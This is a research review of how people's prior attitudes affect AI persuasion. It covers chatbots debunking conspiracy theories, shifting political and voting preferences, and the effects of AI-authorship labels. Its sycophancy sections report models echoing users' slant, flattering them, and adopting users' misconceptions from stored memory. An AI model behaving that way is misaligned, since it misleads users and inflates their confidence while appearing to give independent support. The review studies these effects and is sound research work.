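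None of these measures separates certainty from belief. The closest is a question about whether participants had seriously considered that they might be wrong. The effect was 16.7 points among those who strongly agreed that they had and 8.4 points among those who strongly disagreed. This pattern was significant on its own (p = .045) but not after correcting for the number of questions tested (p = .31).

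Earlier exposure to counterarguments is partly a measure of knowledge. People who had often heard the case against their theory changed their beliefs about as much as the others, though they should have changed them less if familiar arguments are less persuasive. Costello and colleagues suggest that the counterarguments people hear elsewhere are usually generic, while the AI answered their particular reasons. Participants reported how many counterarguments they remembered but not which ones, so some of the AI's evidence may have been new even to those who had heard many.

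Belief fell less among people who had found earlier counterarguments weak (p = .017), although the conversation still lowered it by 9.4 points for those one standard deviation above average on this measure. This result is also not significant after correction for multiple tests. People who have rejected evidence before may tend to reject it again, which could reflect motivated reasoning, a reasonable judgment of poor arguments or a general reluctance to change one's mind.

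Trust in AI moderated the effect more clearly. In the pooled data from three experiments, the effect was 17.4 points among people one standard deviation above average in trust, compared with 10.7 among those one standard deviation below. Open-mindedness, which the researchers measured only in the first 2024 experiment, showed a similar pattern, with effects of about 20 and 12 points. Age, education, religiosity and party made no significant difference in the second 2026 experiment.

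### Arguing against political views

People may defend political opinions more firmly than theories about the moon landing, because these opinions affect how they vote and often match their party's. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on two political issues. They asked 6,157 Americans about either raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents. A chatbot then argued against the view each participant had expressed, while a control group saw nothing political.

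The table shows how much the chatbots raised the share of people who took the chatbot's side, in percentage points.

| Model | Arguing for the policy, to opponents | Arguing against the policy, to supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 | 21 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 17 | 8 |

Disagreement did not stop these chatbots from persuading people. The experiment is weaker evidence about strong disagreement, because a strong opponent who became a mild one did not count as persuaded, while a mild opponent needed to move only a little to count. The chatbots were also more effective when they argued for the liberal position. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether the chatbots made a better case for that position or the conservatives in the sample were easier to persuade.

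Their results complicate the finding that AI persuades through facts. Models told to concentrate on information were no more persuasive overall than models simply told to persuade. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it reduced GPT-5's effect from 20 to 11 points. A chatbot without special instructions probably uses plenty of facts already, so asking for more may add little even if removing them makes it less persuasive. Chen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that forbidding facts makes a model worse at conversation in general.

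Argyle and colleagues found much smaller effects with GPT-4. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, the AI argued against participants' views on immigration or on teachers' political opinions in the classroom, and most versions of the AI shifted those views by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. One version used motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the person finds their own reasons to change. The researchers expected this version to work best because it should avoid provoking counterarguments, but it was often the least effective, which suggests that defensiveness was not the main limit on persuasion.

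*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct test of whether extreme political views block an AI's influence. In one experiment, people talked with a chatbot about a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Afterwards, 99 strong opponents were 14.8 points more favourable on a 100-point scale than those in a control condition, while 209 strong supporters were 5.6 points less favourable. Among 193 people without extreme views, support was 22.7 points higher with a chatbot arguing for the proposal than with one arguing against it, or about 11 points in each direction if both were equally effective.

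Strong opponents therefore seem to have moved at least as far as people with moderate views, and strong supporters about half as far. The strength of their views alone does not explain the difference between opponents and supporters. Supporters may have known more about the drugs or cared more about the result. The estimate for opponents is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 6 to 24 points.

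Studies that compare people who disagree with an AI's position to people who agree have a different problem, because those who agree may already be near the top of the scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 people. The most persuasive AI moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average and 26 points among people who initially disagreed. The larger shift among those who disagreed is partly a ceiling effect, but it also fits the Bayesian model, in which the doubter moved more than the believer.

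### Party loyalty

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 often moved Democrats and Republicans against their own party's usual position. This is weak evidence about strong attitudes, because the researchers deliberately chose obscure topics for the opinion task, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Many participants supported a party but had no firm opinion on these topics.

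In a second task, which involved more familiar priorities, participants acted as a city's mayor, divided money among four services and discussed their choices with the chatbot. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut that of public safety by 6.6. The concessions were larger in this task, but the city was imaginary, and participants may have treated the chatbot as a colleague whose suggestions deserved some weight, since nearly half asked for its opinion.

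The researchers also conclude that knowing more about AI slightly reduced the chatbot's influence, while recognising its bias did not. The evidence for both conclusions is weak, because their models included AI knowledge and bias recognition only as control variables, which does not test whether either one changed the chatbot's influence.

Elections are a harder test of party loyalty. Lin and colleagues had chatbots support one of the two leading candidates in national elections in three countries, and measured participants' preference between the two on a 100-point scale. The table shows the average difference in preference between people whose chatbots supported opposite candidates.

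| Election | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 |

According to Nature Asia (2025), all three differences were significant, and participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to use facts, the difference fell by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. Facts therefore seem to matter for political persuasion as well as for conspiracy beliefs. The chatbots' claims were not always accurate, however, and Vargiu and Nai note that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

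The small American effect fits the idea that party identity protects attitudes, since loyalty to Donald Trump or Kamala Harris was closely tied to party. But Americans had also heard a lot about Trump over the previous nine years, so the chatbots may have had little new to tell them. The experiments differed in other ways too, such as that some American conversations focused on the candidates' personalities, which persuaded people less than talking about policy did.

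People can also change an opinion without changing how they feel about people who disagree with them. In experiments by Argyle and colleagues, participants moved toward their opponents' position on immigration but did not come to see them as more reasonable or more deserving of respect. An AI may therefore persuade someone on several policies but have little effect on their vote.

The conspiracy experiments do not show whether beliefs tied to a political party are harder to change. Participants chose their own theories, and few chose any one topic. The effect did not differ significantly between topics (p = .274), but with such small groups the analysis could have missed a large difference, such as a theory about a stolen election being much harder to dislodge than one about aliens.

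### Who took part, and how long the change lasted

People with the strongest attitudes may not take part in online experiments. Costello and colleagues point out that participants signed up without knowing the study was about conspiracy theories, and few left once they found out. But people who distrust universities may avoid academic surveys. In the first 2026 experiment, only about 28% of participants in the versions with evidence called their theory very or extremely important. Participants were also more educated and less religious than Americans in general, although neither characteristic significantly changed the effect.

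Dropouts are a smaller concern. In the second experiment, 5.1% of people left during or after the original conversation, compared with 2.4% for the unrelated chat. If no one who left had changed their belief, the effect would still have been 12.5 points.

Participants had to complete the conversation to finish the study, but a believer at home can close the chat or never start one. Vargiu and Nai make a similar point about politics, where people choose their sources and hear competing messages. Strong attitudes might therefore limit an AI's influence by leading people to avoid unwelcome answers, even if those answers would persuade them.

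The effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two months in the 2024 research, while the effect on voters seems to have faded faster. When Lin and colleagues followed up with their American participants more than a month later, they estimated that about a third of the initial change in candidate preference remained, based on how closely each person's later change matched their immediate change. Comparing the groups directly at follow-up gave an estimate of about a quarter, but that remaining effect could be due to chance. This faster fading may be because voters keep hearing arguments for both sides during a campaign, whereas someone who has given up a theory about the moon landing may not hear much more about it. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so we don't know how many people who changed sides on the minimum wage or college fees later changed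 back.

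## When the AI's answer has been shaped by the user's own view

Prior attitudes can affect what an AI writes as well as how people read it. In most of the experiments on strong attitudes, researchers decided which side the AI would argue. Outside an experiment, users influence this themselves, often without noticing. The woman who opposes the nuclear power station might ask a chatbot "why is nuclear power dangerous?", while a neighbour who favours it asks "how safe is nuclear power?". They may get different answers, each closer to what the person already thought.

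An AI can pick up a user's view from the wording of a question, an opinion stated in the conversation, or a record of earlier conversations. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers measure it in different ways. Some count agreement with false claims, while others count support for the user's politics, approval of the user's conduct in a quarrel, or failure to question the assumptions behind a request for advice.

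### Questions that lean toward an answer

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and for a search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned toward one answer. These terms tended to lean toward what the person believed, though the correlations were weak (.13 to .24). The correlation was .34 in another group of 713 people, who each chose a food whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of this second group said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed.

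Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 774 people to see ChatGPT's answer to one of two queries slanted in opposite directions, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The answers came from an early model, GPT-3.5, and acknowledged the other side. The two groups' beliefs still differed afterwards by about half a standard deviation on nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime. Because the assignment was random, the answers must have caused the difference.

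That experiment does not show how much people's own wording preserves their beliefs. In another, 751 people rated the health effects of caffeine before and after a Google search. Half used their own search term and half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own term, each additional point of initial belief was associated with 0.64 more points of final belief, compared with 0.55 among those who used the broad term, a significant difference (p = .029). But the slant of people's own terms accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64. Most of the persistence had other causes, such as people giving little weight to a single search.

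Leung and Urminsky also had 793 people write a chatbot a question about how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave a broader answer covering pros, cons and several perspectives. People who got the broad answer had a more positive view of ageing (3.98 compared with 3.40) and found the answer just as useful and relevant. The researchers describe this as more belief updating, but they measured beliefs only afterwards. The result shows that broad answers changed the average belief, but not whether people who had started far apart moved closer together. The caffeine experiment, in which they measured beliefs before and after, is better evidence of updating.

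Users can only partly correct for slanted questions. When participants first considered how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs, the gap between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks fell from 1.67 points to 0.87. Where one side is false, broader answers can expose people to misinformation that a narrow question would not have turned up.

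### Whether models follow the user's slant

In *Confirmation bias in search*, Stafford describes asking Google whether Sheffield was a safe city and reading that it was one of the safest major cities in the UK. When Stafford asked whether it was unsafe, the answer ranked Sheffield as the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire, although it is the only major city there. But other people who tried both questions got answers that agreed with each other, so such examples prove little without systematic tests.

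*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of political questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the answer supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. On average, answers moved 0.74 points on a five-point scale toward the side the terms suggested. Questions with opposing assumptions built in produced a larger gap of 1.14 points, although part of it may reflect agreement with the assumption rather than a different view of the policy.

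Telling the model about the user's politics also changed its answers. Among the models with enough usable answers, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. *AI Pandering* reports that models adapt to users in this way quickly in conversation, and most strongly when users hold extreme views. Beyond politics, *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on subjects including law, medicine and finance, and found that models that did well on each wording of a question could still answer inconsistently across wordings.

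Models differ in how much they follow the user's view. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, gave six models 50 questions on public policy, such as whether to cancel student debt, and told them which way the user leaned. GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly supported whatever the user favoured. The researchers also made the models choose a side, and Grok 4.6 tended to argue for the one it had chosen. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. All six could argue either side on request, so the differences probably come from training, not ability.

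When GPT-5.6 Terra agrees with a user about student debt, it is therefore mostly repeating the user's own view, while agreement from Grok is closer to a second opinion. Users can seldom tell the difference. Across all the topics Pradhan and colleagues tested, 85% of the replies that argued one-sidedly against the user's position did not present the argument as the model's own view.

### Agreement, flattery and trust

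An AI can agree with people without flattering them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either took the participant's side or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. The table shows how authentic participants found the chatbot on a seven-point scale.

| Tone | Took the participant's side | Presented both sides |
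|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Participants found a chatbot that agreed with them less authentic than a balanced one when it praised them, but more authentic when it did not (p = .033 for the interaction). Those who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more, and Sun and Wang conclude that agreement without praise could lead people to trust a chatbot too much. The evidence for trust is indirect because the study did not directly control how authentic the chatbot seemed, and people who already trusted it may have found it more authentic. If the conclusion is right, users will trust sycophancy most when it comes without praise, which is also when it is hardest to notice.

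Participants' average attitude toward self-driving cars did not change significantly (p = .397). The average is a poor test of whether agreement affects attitudes, because a chatbot that agreed with everybody would push supporters and opponents in opposite directions, and the shifts would cancel out. But most individuals also changed their attitude only slightly or not at all.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) examined flattery separately from the slant of the information. Participants saw AI search results for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates, written in a neutral or highly sycophantic tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and the tone had a smaller effect of its own. Both effects were weaker among people who had come across ranked-choice voting before, which resembles what Xu and colleagues found for favourable health summaries.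 Because the researchers assigned the slant regardless of what participants thought, the experiment doesn't show what happens when an AI repeats the user's opinion.

Personal disputes give an AI more opportunity to take the user's side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and considered them less biased, according to a summary in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026).

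### How much an echo is worth

Someone who thinks an AI is unbiased will treat its agreement as independent support. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and a user is 60% sure of their own answer. If the AI ignores the user's view, it will agree 80% of the time when the user is right and 20% of the time when the user is wrong. Agreement is four times as likely when the user is right, so it raises the user's odds from 1.5 (0.6/0.4) to 6, or a probability of 86%.

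Now suppose that the AI simply repeats the user's answer half the time and otherwise works as before. The probability that it agrees is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the user is right

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if the user is wrong

The likelihood ratio is only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the user's odds should rise from 1.5 to 2.25, a probability of 69%. But a user who ignores the AI's tendency to echo their view will still go to 86%.

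Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 such users, 600 are right and 400 are wrong. The AI agrees with 540 of those who are right and 240 of those who are wrong, so 540 of the 780 users it agrees with, or 69%, are right.

| How often the AI echoes the user | Ratio for agreement | Correct belief after agreement | Correct belief after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 86% | 27% |
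| Half the time | 1.5 | 69% | 27% |
| Nine times in ten | 1.07 | 62% | 27% |
| Always | 1 | 60% | (never disagrees) |

When an AI sometimes echoes the user's view, its disagreement becomes rarer but no less informative. Suppose an AI would disagree with 20% of users who are right and 80% of users who are wrong. If it instead echoes the user half the time, those figures fall to 10% and 40%, but the ratio is still one to four. Users should therefore take disagreement seriously, even from an AI that usually agrees with them.

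Users who ignore the AI's echoing also become more confident on average, whether or not they are right. In a group that starts out 60% confident, and in which 60% are right, an AI that echoes half the time leads 78% to hear agreement and become 86% confident, while 22% hear disagreement and drop to 27%. Their average confidence rises to 73%. It would have stayed at 60% if they had applied Bayes' rule correctly, and it rises because they count their own opinion twice.

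### Whether users allow for the echo

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less harm than the example might suggest. They had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either at once or after chatting with a chatbot for a few minutes. The chatbot was sycophantic: 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet the chats narrowed the gap between the decisions of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who had no chat. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chats would widen it.

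However, when the researchers instructed the chatbot to make participants feel confident in their leaning, the share of considerations supporting that leaning rose to 77%, and decisions were no longer significantly closer together than without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some sycophancy and discount it, but do not notice when there is more than usual. Consistent with this, decisions converged more among people who used AI at least weekly.

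The results do not prove that users discount answers that echo their own views. People on both sides heard some of the same facts, and 38% of what the chatbot raised went against the user's leaning, so their decisions could have converged even if they believed everything it told them. Many of the tasks were also unfamiliar problems about money, on which few people have firm views.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' political attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged participants had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots' one-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, while their validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on attitudes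 in this research, so the result applies to unusually agreeable chatbots.

Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which is the congruence effect again. They were right about the disagreeable chatbots but wrong about the sycophantic ones. A chatbot instructed to disagree gives no more evidence about the truth than one instructed to agree.

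An AI can also mislead people through its choice of true examples. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three were even. Someone who guesses "increases by two" learns nothing from seeing 8-10-12, because it fits both the guess and the real rule. The table shows three of the five groups.

| Source of further examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
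|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| GPT-5.1 told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically why this happens. A Bayesian who treats examples chosen to fit a guess as a fair sample becomes surer of the guess without getting closer to the truth, even with no wish to be right. However, the game is artificial, and GPT-5.1 may have treated a stated guess as a request for an example that fitted it. Most conversations also include more than examples, such as the opposing considerations in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

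Warning users about sycophancy may not be enough. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly rational user and found that a sycophantic chatbot could lead them to become confident in false beliefs. This happened even when the chatbot never invented facts and the user knew it might be sycophantic. A user who knows that an AI sometimes echoes its users still can't tell whether its agreement should leave them 69% or 86% confident.

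### Chatbots that remember

Users can sometimes avoid having their views echoed back by asking a neutral question and leaving out their opinion. This works less well if the chatbot has stored what they said in earlier conversations.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students, then tested how models gave personal advice with and without this material. Adding a short memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. Some of the increase may be unrelated to the user, because conversations the researchers made up also made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout more agreeable. Explanations of political topics reflected participants' views more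 closely only when the model could infer those views from the conversations.

Storing conversations as notes in a memory system can make a model more likely to adopt a user's mistaken view. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, and later asked the model a question on the same topic. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the history switched to the user's wrong answer. When given the full conversation, GPT-5.2 switched on 1.1% of science questions and 5.7% of moral ones. When given notes from three commercial memory systems, it switched on 2.6% to 3.7% of science questions and 18% to 41% of moral ones.

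Bensal and colleagues think the main reason is that the notes keep the user's claim but leave out the correction that followed it. When the simulated user had accepted the correction, the rate of switching on moral questions fell from 42% to 7% with one of the systems. Memory also corrected many of the model's wrong answers when the user had been right. An AI with a memory is therefore more likely to agree with the user whether or not the user is right, so its agreement is weak evidence for the user's view.

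Thaler and Wang (2026) registered an experiment at University College London, *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, to test whether people overlook the influence of their own views on an AI's answers. They planned to recruit about 1,000 participants between 27 August and 30 September 2026. The registration describes only the design. Participants first tell an AI interviewer what they think of President Trump's policies on trade and the economy, and whether they expect public approval of them to rise or fall. They then estimate the probability that his approval rating on each issue will rise over the next month, and can earn a bonus for accuracy. A fifth do this without help. The others can ask GPT-5.6 Sol for a prediction, and for about half of them the model has access to their interview.

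Thaler and Wang expect that when the AI has a participant's interview, its predictions will lean toward what that participant already thought. They also expect participants who foresee a rise and those who foresee a fall to end up further apart. A wider gap alone would not prove that participants overlook the lean, because those who rightly discounted the predictions for it would also stay closer to their first view. The planned comparison of how much weight participants give to predictions made with and without the interview is more informative. If the predictions made with the interview lean toward participants' own views, and participants give them as much weight as those made without it, they are making the same mistake as the user who goes to 86%.

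## Attitudes toward AI itself: general trust, labels and warnings

How much weight people give an AI's answer also depends on what they think of AI itself. The woman who opposes the power station has a low opinion of both nuclear power and chatbots. Her opinion of nuclear power should make her doubt a chatbot that calls it safe and believe one that calls it dangerous, but her opinion of chatbots should make her doubt both answers, as well as anything a chatbot tells her about Brazil.

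AI text tends to influence people more when they trust AI in general, as Xu and colleagues found with search summaries and Costello and colleagues found with conversations about conspiracy theories. But neither team manipulated participants' trust, so it may be a proxy for something else, such as a readiness to believe what one reads. Other researchers have tried to get closer to the cause by using labels to change who seems to have written a text, or by telling people something about AI to change their opinion of it.

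### The machine heuristic

An AI label could raise trust as well as lower it. Some people believe that machines are more objective, accurate and unbiased than people, a rule of thumb called the machine heuristic. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, trace it to a 2008 model by the communication researcher Sundar. In that model, features of a technology prompt mental shortcuts for judging credibility. A text that seems to come from a machine makes readers think of objectivity, while one that seems to come from a person makes them think of expertise and authority.

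Someone who suspects that every newspaper has an agenda may therefore prefer a chatbot's account of a nuclear accident. Someone who thinks that judging risk takes experience, or who wants a person to be accountable for mistakes, may prefer an engineer's. If a study includes both kinds of reader, their reactions to an AI label can cancel out, and the average will wrongly suggest that readers don't care whether AI wrote the text. The heuristic is unreliable for chatbots that adapt their answers to the user's opinion.

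### Labels and persuasion

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have created similar rules but did not pass. Supporters of such rules hope readers will think more critically about text if they know an AI wrote it.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues tested how authorship labels affect persuasion in 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message supporting a policy on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human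 policy expert had, and some were not told who wrote it. All participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (p = .27) and 0.11 points larger than with no label (p = .91). The labels also did not significantly affect how accurate participants thought the message was, how confident they were in their own view, or whether they would share the message.

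Inattention does not explain this, because 92% of participants who saw a label believed it. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who did not believe the label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, which was still not quite significant (p = .063). The AI label may therefore reduce persuasion slightly. In the full sample, the 95% confidence intervals include reductions of up to 2.9 points compared with the human label and up to 1.7 points compared with no label. The comparison with no label matters more for policy, since most proposed rules would leave human writing unlabeled.

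The researchers also tested whether the effect of the labels depended on party, education, age, experience with AI tools or self-rated prior knowledge of the policy. Only age made a significant difference. Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one (by 3.13 points, p = .044). But the experiment could have missed large differences. If a characteristic split the sample in half, the gap between the AI and human labels would have had to differ by about 5.3 points between the halves for the experiment to have 80% power to detect the difference. That is more than half the average effect of the messages.

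The result for prior knowledge concerns only the effect of the label. Knowledge could still have weakened the AI message's influence equally under every label, but the experiment could not test this because it had no control group that did not read the message.

The researchers chose policies that people seldom discuss, because weak prior attitudes leave more room for persuasion. They argue that this gave the labels the best chance of making a difference, but it may have reduced that chance. People with firm views may look for a reason to dismiss an unwelcome argument, and an AI label could give them one. A label might therefore matter more on abortion or gun laws than on pay for college athletes.

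The label may also have made the AI's message more persuasive by describing the model as an expert. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider participants' general acceptance of AI or aversion to it. The label could have made the message more persuasive to people who think machines are objective and less persuasive to people who distrust them, with no effect on average.

Other experiments have found that people are less persuaded by messages that seem to come from an AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed Covid-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversation reduced their belief in the theories, and the reduction was larger when they thought they were talking to a person. The review also describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made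 corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it.

### Labels and credibility

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labeling content as AI-generated lowered readers' ratings of its accuracy but had only limited broader effects. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that people doubted labeled headlines even if they were true or a person had written them, because they assumed that AI had done all the work.

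An argument for importing drugs can be equally good whoever wrote it, but headlines and images contain no argument to check, so people have little to go on except the source. A picture of a flood, for example, is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

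News articles fall in between, and the evidence is mixed. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of how audiences respond to AI involvement in news. The table shows how audiences responded when the apparent author was an AI rather than a journalist, in the studies that reported enough detail.

| Effect of AI authorship | Studies of credibility | Studies of trust |
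|---|---|---|
| Higher | 6 | 0 |
| Lower | 5 | 4 |
| No difference | 8 | 6 |
| Mixed, or dependent on conditions | 9 | 5 |

Licenji and Hoxha conclude that AI authorship carries no consistent penalty. They suggest that readers may find an article believable but still object to a news organisation handing its work to AI, which would explain why no study found higher trust. However, the count does not reflect effect sizes, and a small study that found no difference may have missed a real one. Only nine of the 47 studies tested moderators. Their results suggest that responses are more likely to depend on readers' views when the topic is political, and that familiarity with AI makes some readers think of efficiency and others of a lack of accountability.

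### A label on true and false posts

A useful label would make readers more sceptical of false text without making them doubt true text. Lin and Zhang tested whether labels do this by showing 433 people in China eight short posts on food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social media site Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated popular rumours. Each post was randomly shown with or without a red notice that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated the credibility of each post from 1 to 5.

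The label lowered credibility ratings for true posts by 0.21 points and raised them for false posts by 0.71 points. Without the label, participants rated true posts 0.84 points higher than false ones. With it, they could no longer tell the two apart and rated false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the machine heuristic made the false posts seem objective, and that people value AI's explanations of correct science less because they see AI as competent but cold. The experiment measured neither belief, and it is unclear why people would apply one to false posts and the other to true ones. Perhaps readers who saw the label judged the source instead of the content, and so rated all the labeled posts about the same. This would explain why the gap between true and false posts disappeared, but not why ratings of the false posts rose so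 much more than ratings of the true ones fell.

The result needs repeating because eight posts are too few to show that the pattern holds for science texts in general. The researchers acknowledge that they had little statistical power to detect differences between posts. Every participant could see both labelled and unlabelled posts, so the absence of a label may have suggested a human author. The researchers note that people in China tend to view AI more favourably than people in Western countries, but they did not test whether this affected the result.

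Americans who read a misleading AI-written article did not clearly show the same effect. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, gave people an article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everybody. In two experiments with a total of 1,223 people, the article influenced their reasoning whether it named ChatGPT or "Alex Kennedy" as its author. Its influence was slightly greater when it named ChatGPT, but the difference was not significant in either experiment (p = .16 and .20).

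### Whether people who dislike AI react more to a label

An AI label should matter most to people with strong opinions about AI. Lin and Zhang measured negative attitudes with eight statements about AI's errors, ethics and effects on society. The table shows how many points the label changed credibility for people with average negativity and for those one standard deviation below and above it.

| Attitude toward AI | False posts on food | True posts on food | True posts on disease |
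|---|---|---|---|
| Less negative | +1.42 | −0.19 | +0.01 |
| Average | +1.05 | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| More negative | +0.69 | −0.44 | −0.22 |

People with more negative attitudes toward AI gave less credit to labeled false posts on food, which offered them some protection, but they also doubted labeled true posts more. Attitudes toward AI made no significant difference for false posts on disease.

Involvement, or how relevant participants found the topic, mattered less. It made no significant difference in three of the four tests. In the other, on false posts about disease, the label raised credibility more among involved readers. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected involved readers to concentrate on the content and pay less attention to the label.

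An earlier American study, *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (Lim and Schmälzle, 2024), found a different pattern. In its first experiment, 142 young adults rated how well 15 AI-written anti-vaping messages and 15 tweets by people discouraged vaping. Without source labels, the AI messages scored 0.13 points higher than the tweets on a five-point scale (p < .001). With accurate labels, they scored 0.02 points higher. The labels did not significantly change how participants ranked the messages.

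The second experiment, with 183 adults, added a measure of negative attitudes toward AI. The table shows how many points higher the AI messages scored than the tweets.

| Attitude toward AI | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Less negative | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| More negative | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Labels reduced the AI messages' advantage most among people with the least negative attitudes toward AI, and did not reduce it among those with the most negative attitudes. This pattern was significant (p = .018), but Lim and Schmälzle had not expected it. When participants instead chose the five best messages, those with average attitudes picked about half a message fewer from the AI if they saw labels (p = .023), and this effect did not vary significantly with attitudes (p = .73).

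The two studies' results therefore differ on whether disliking AI strengthens the effect of a label. The studies also measured different things, and a person can consider a message credible without thinking it would discourage vaping. In both studies, participants reported their attitudes toward AI after reading the messages, and reading them may have changed those attitudes.

### Lowering trust without lowering influence

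In two experiments, Spearing and colleagues tested whether reducing people's general trust in AI would also reduce its influence on them. Some participants first read a passage about AI's weaknesses, such as its tendency to reproduce human biases and invent facts. The passage lowered trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but it did not significantly reduce the influence of the misleading article that followed (p = .60 and .07). Neither ChatGPT's disclaimer that it can make mistakes nor a passage praising AI affected trust or influence.

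In the second experiment, some participants instead read a correction after the article. It explained that several of the article's claims were misleading and summarised criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence (p = .008). Combining the passage and the correction worked better than either alone and left no detectable influence.

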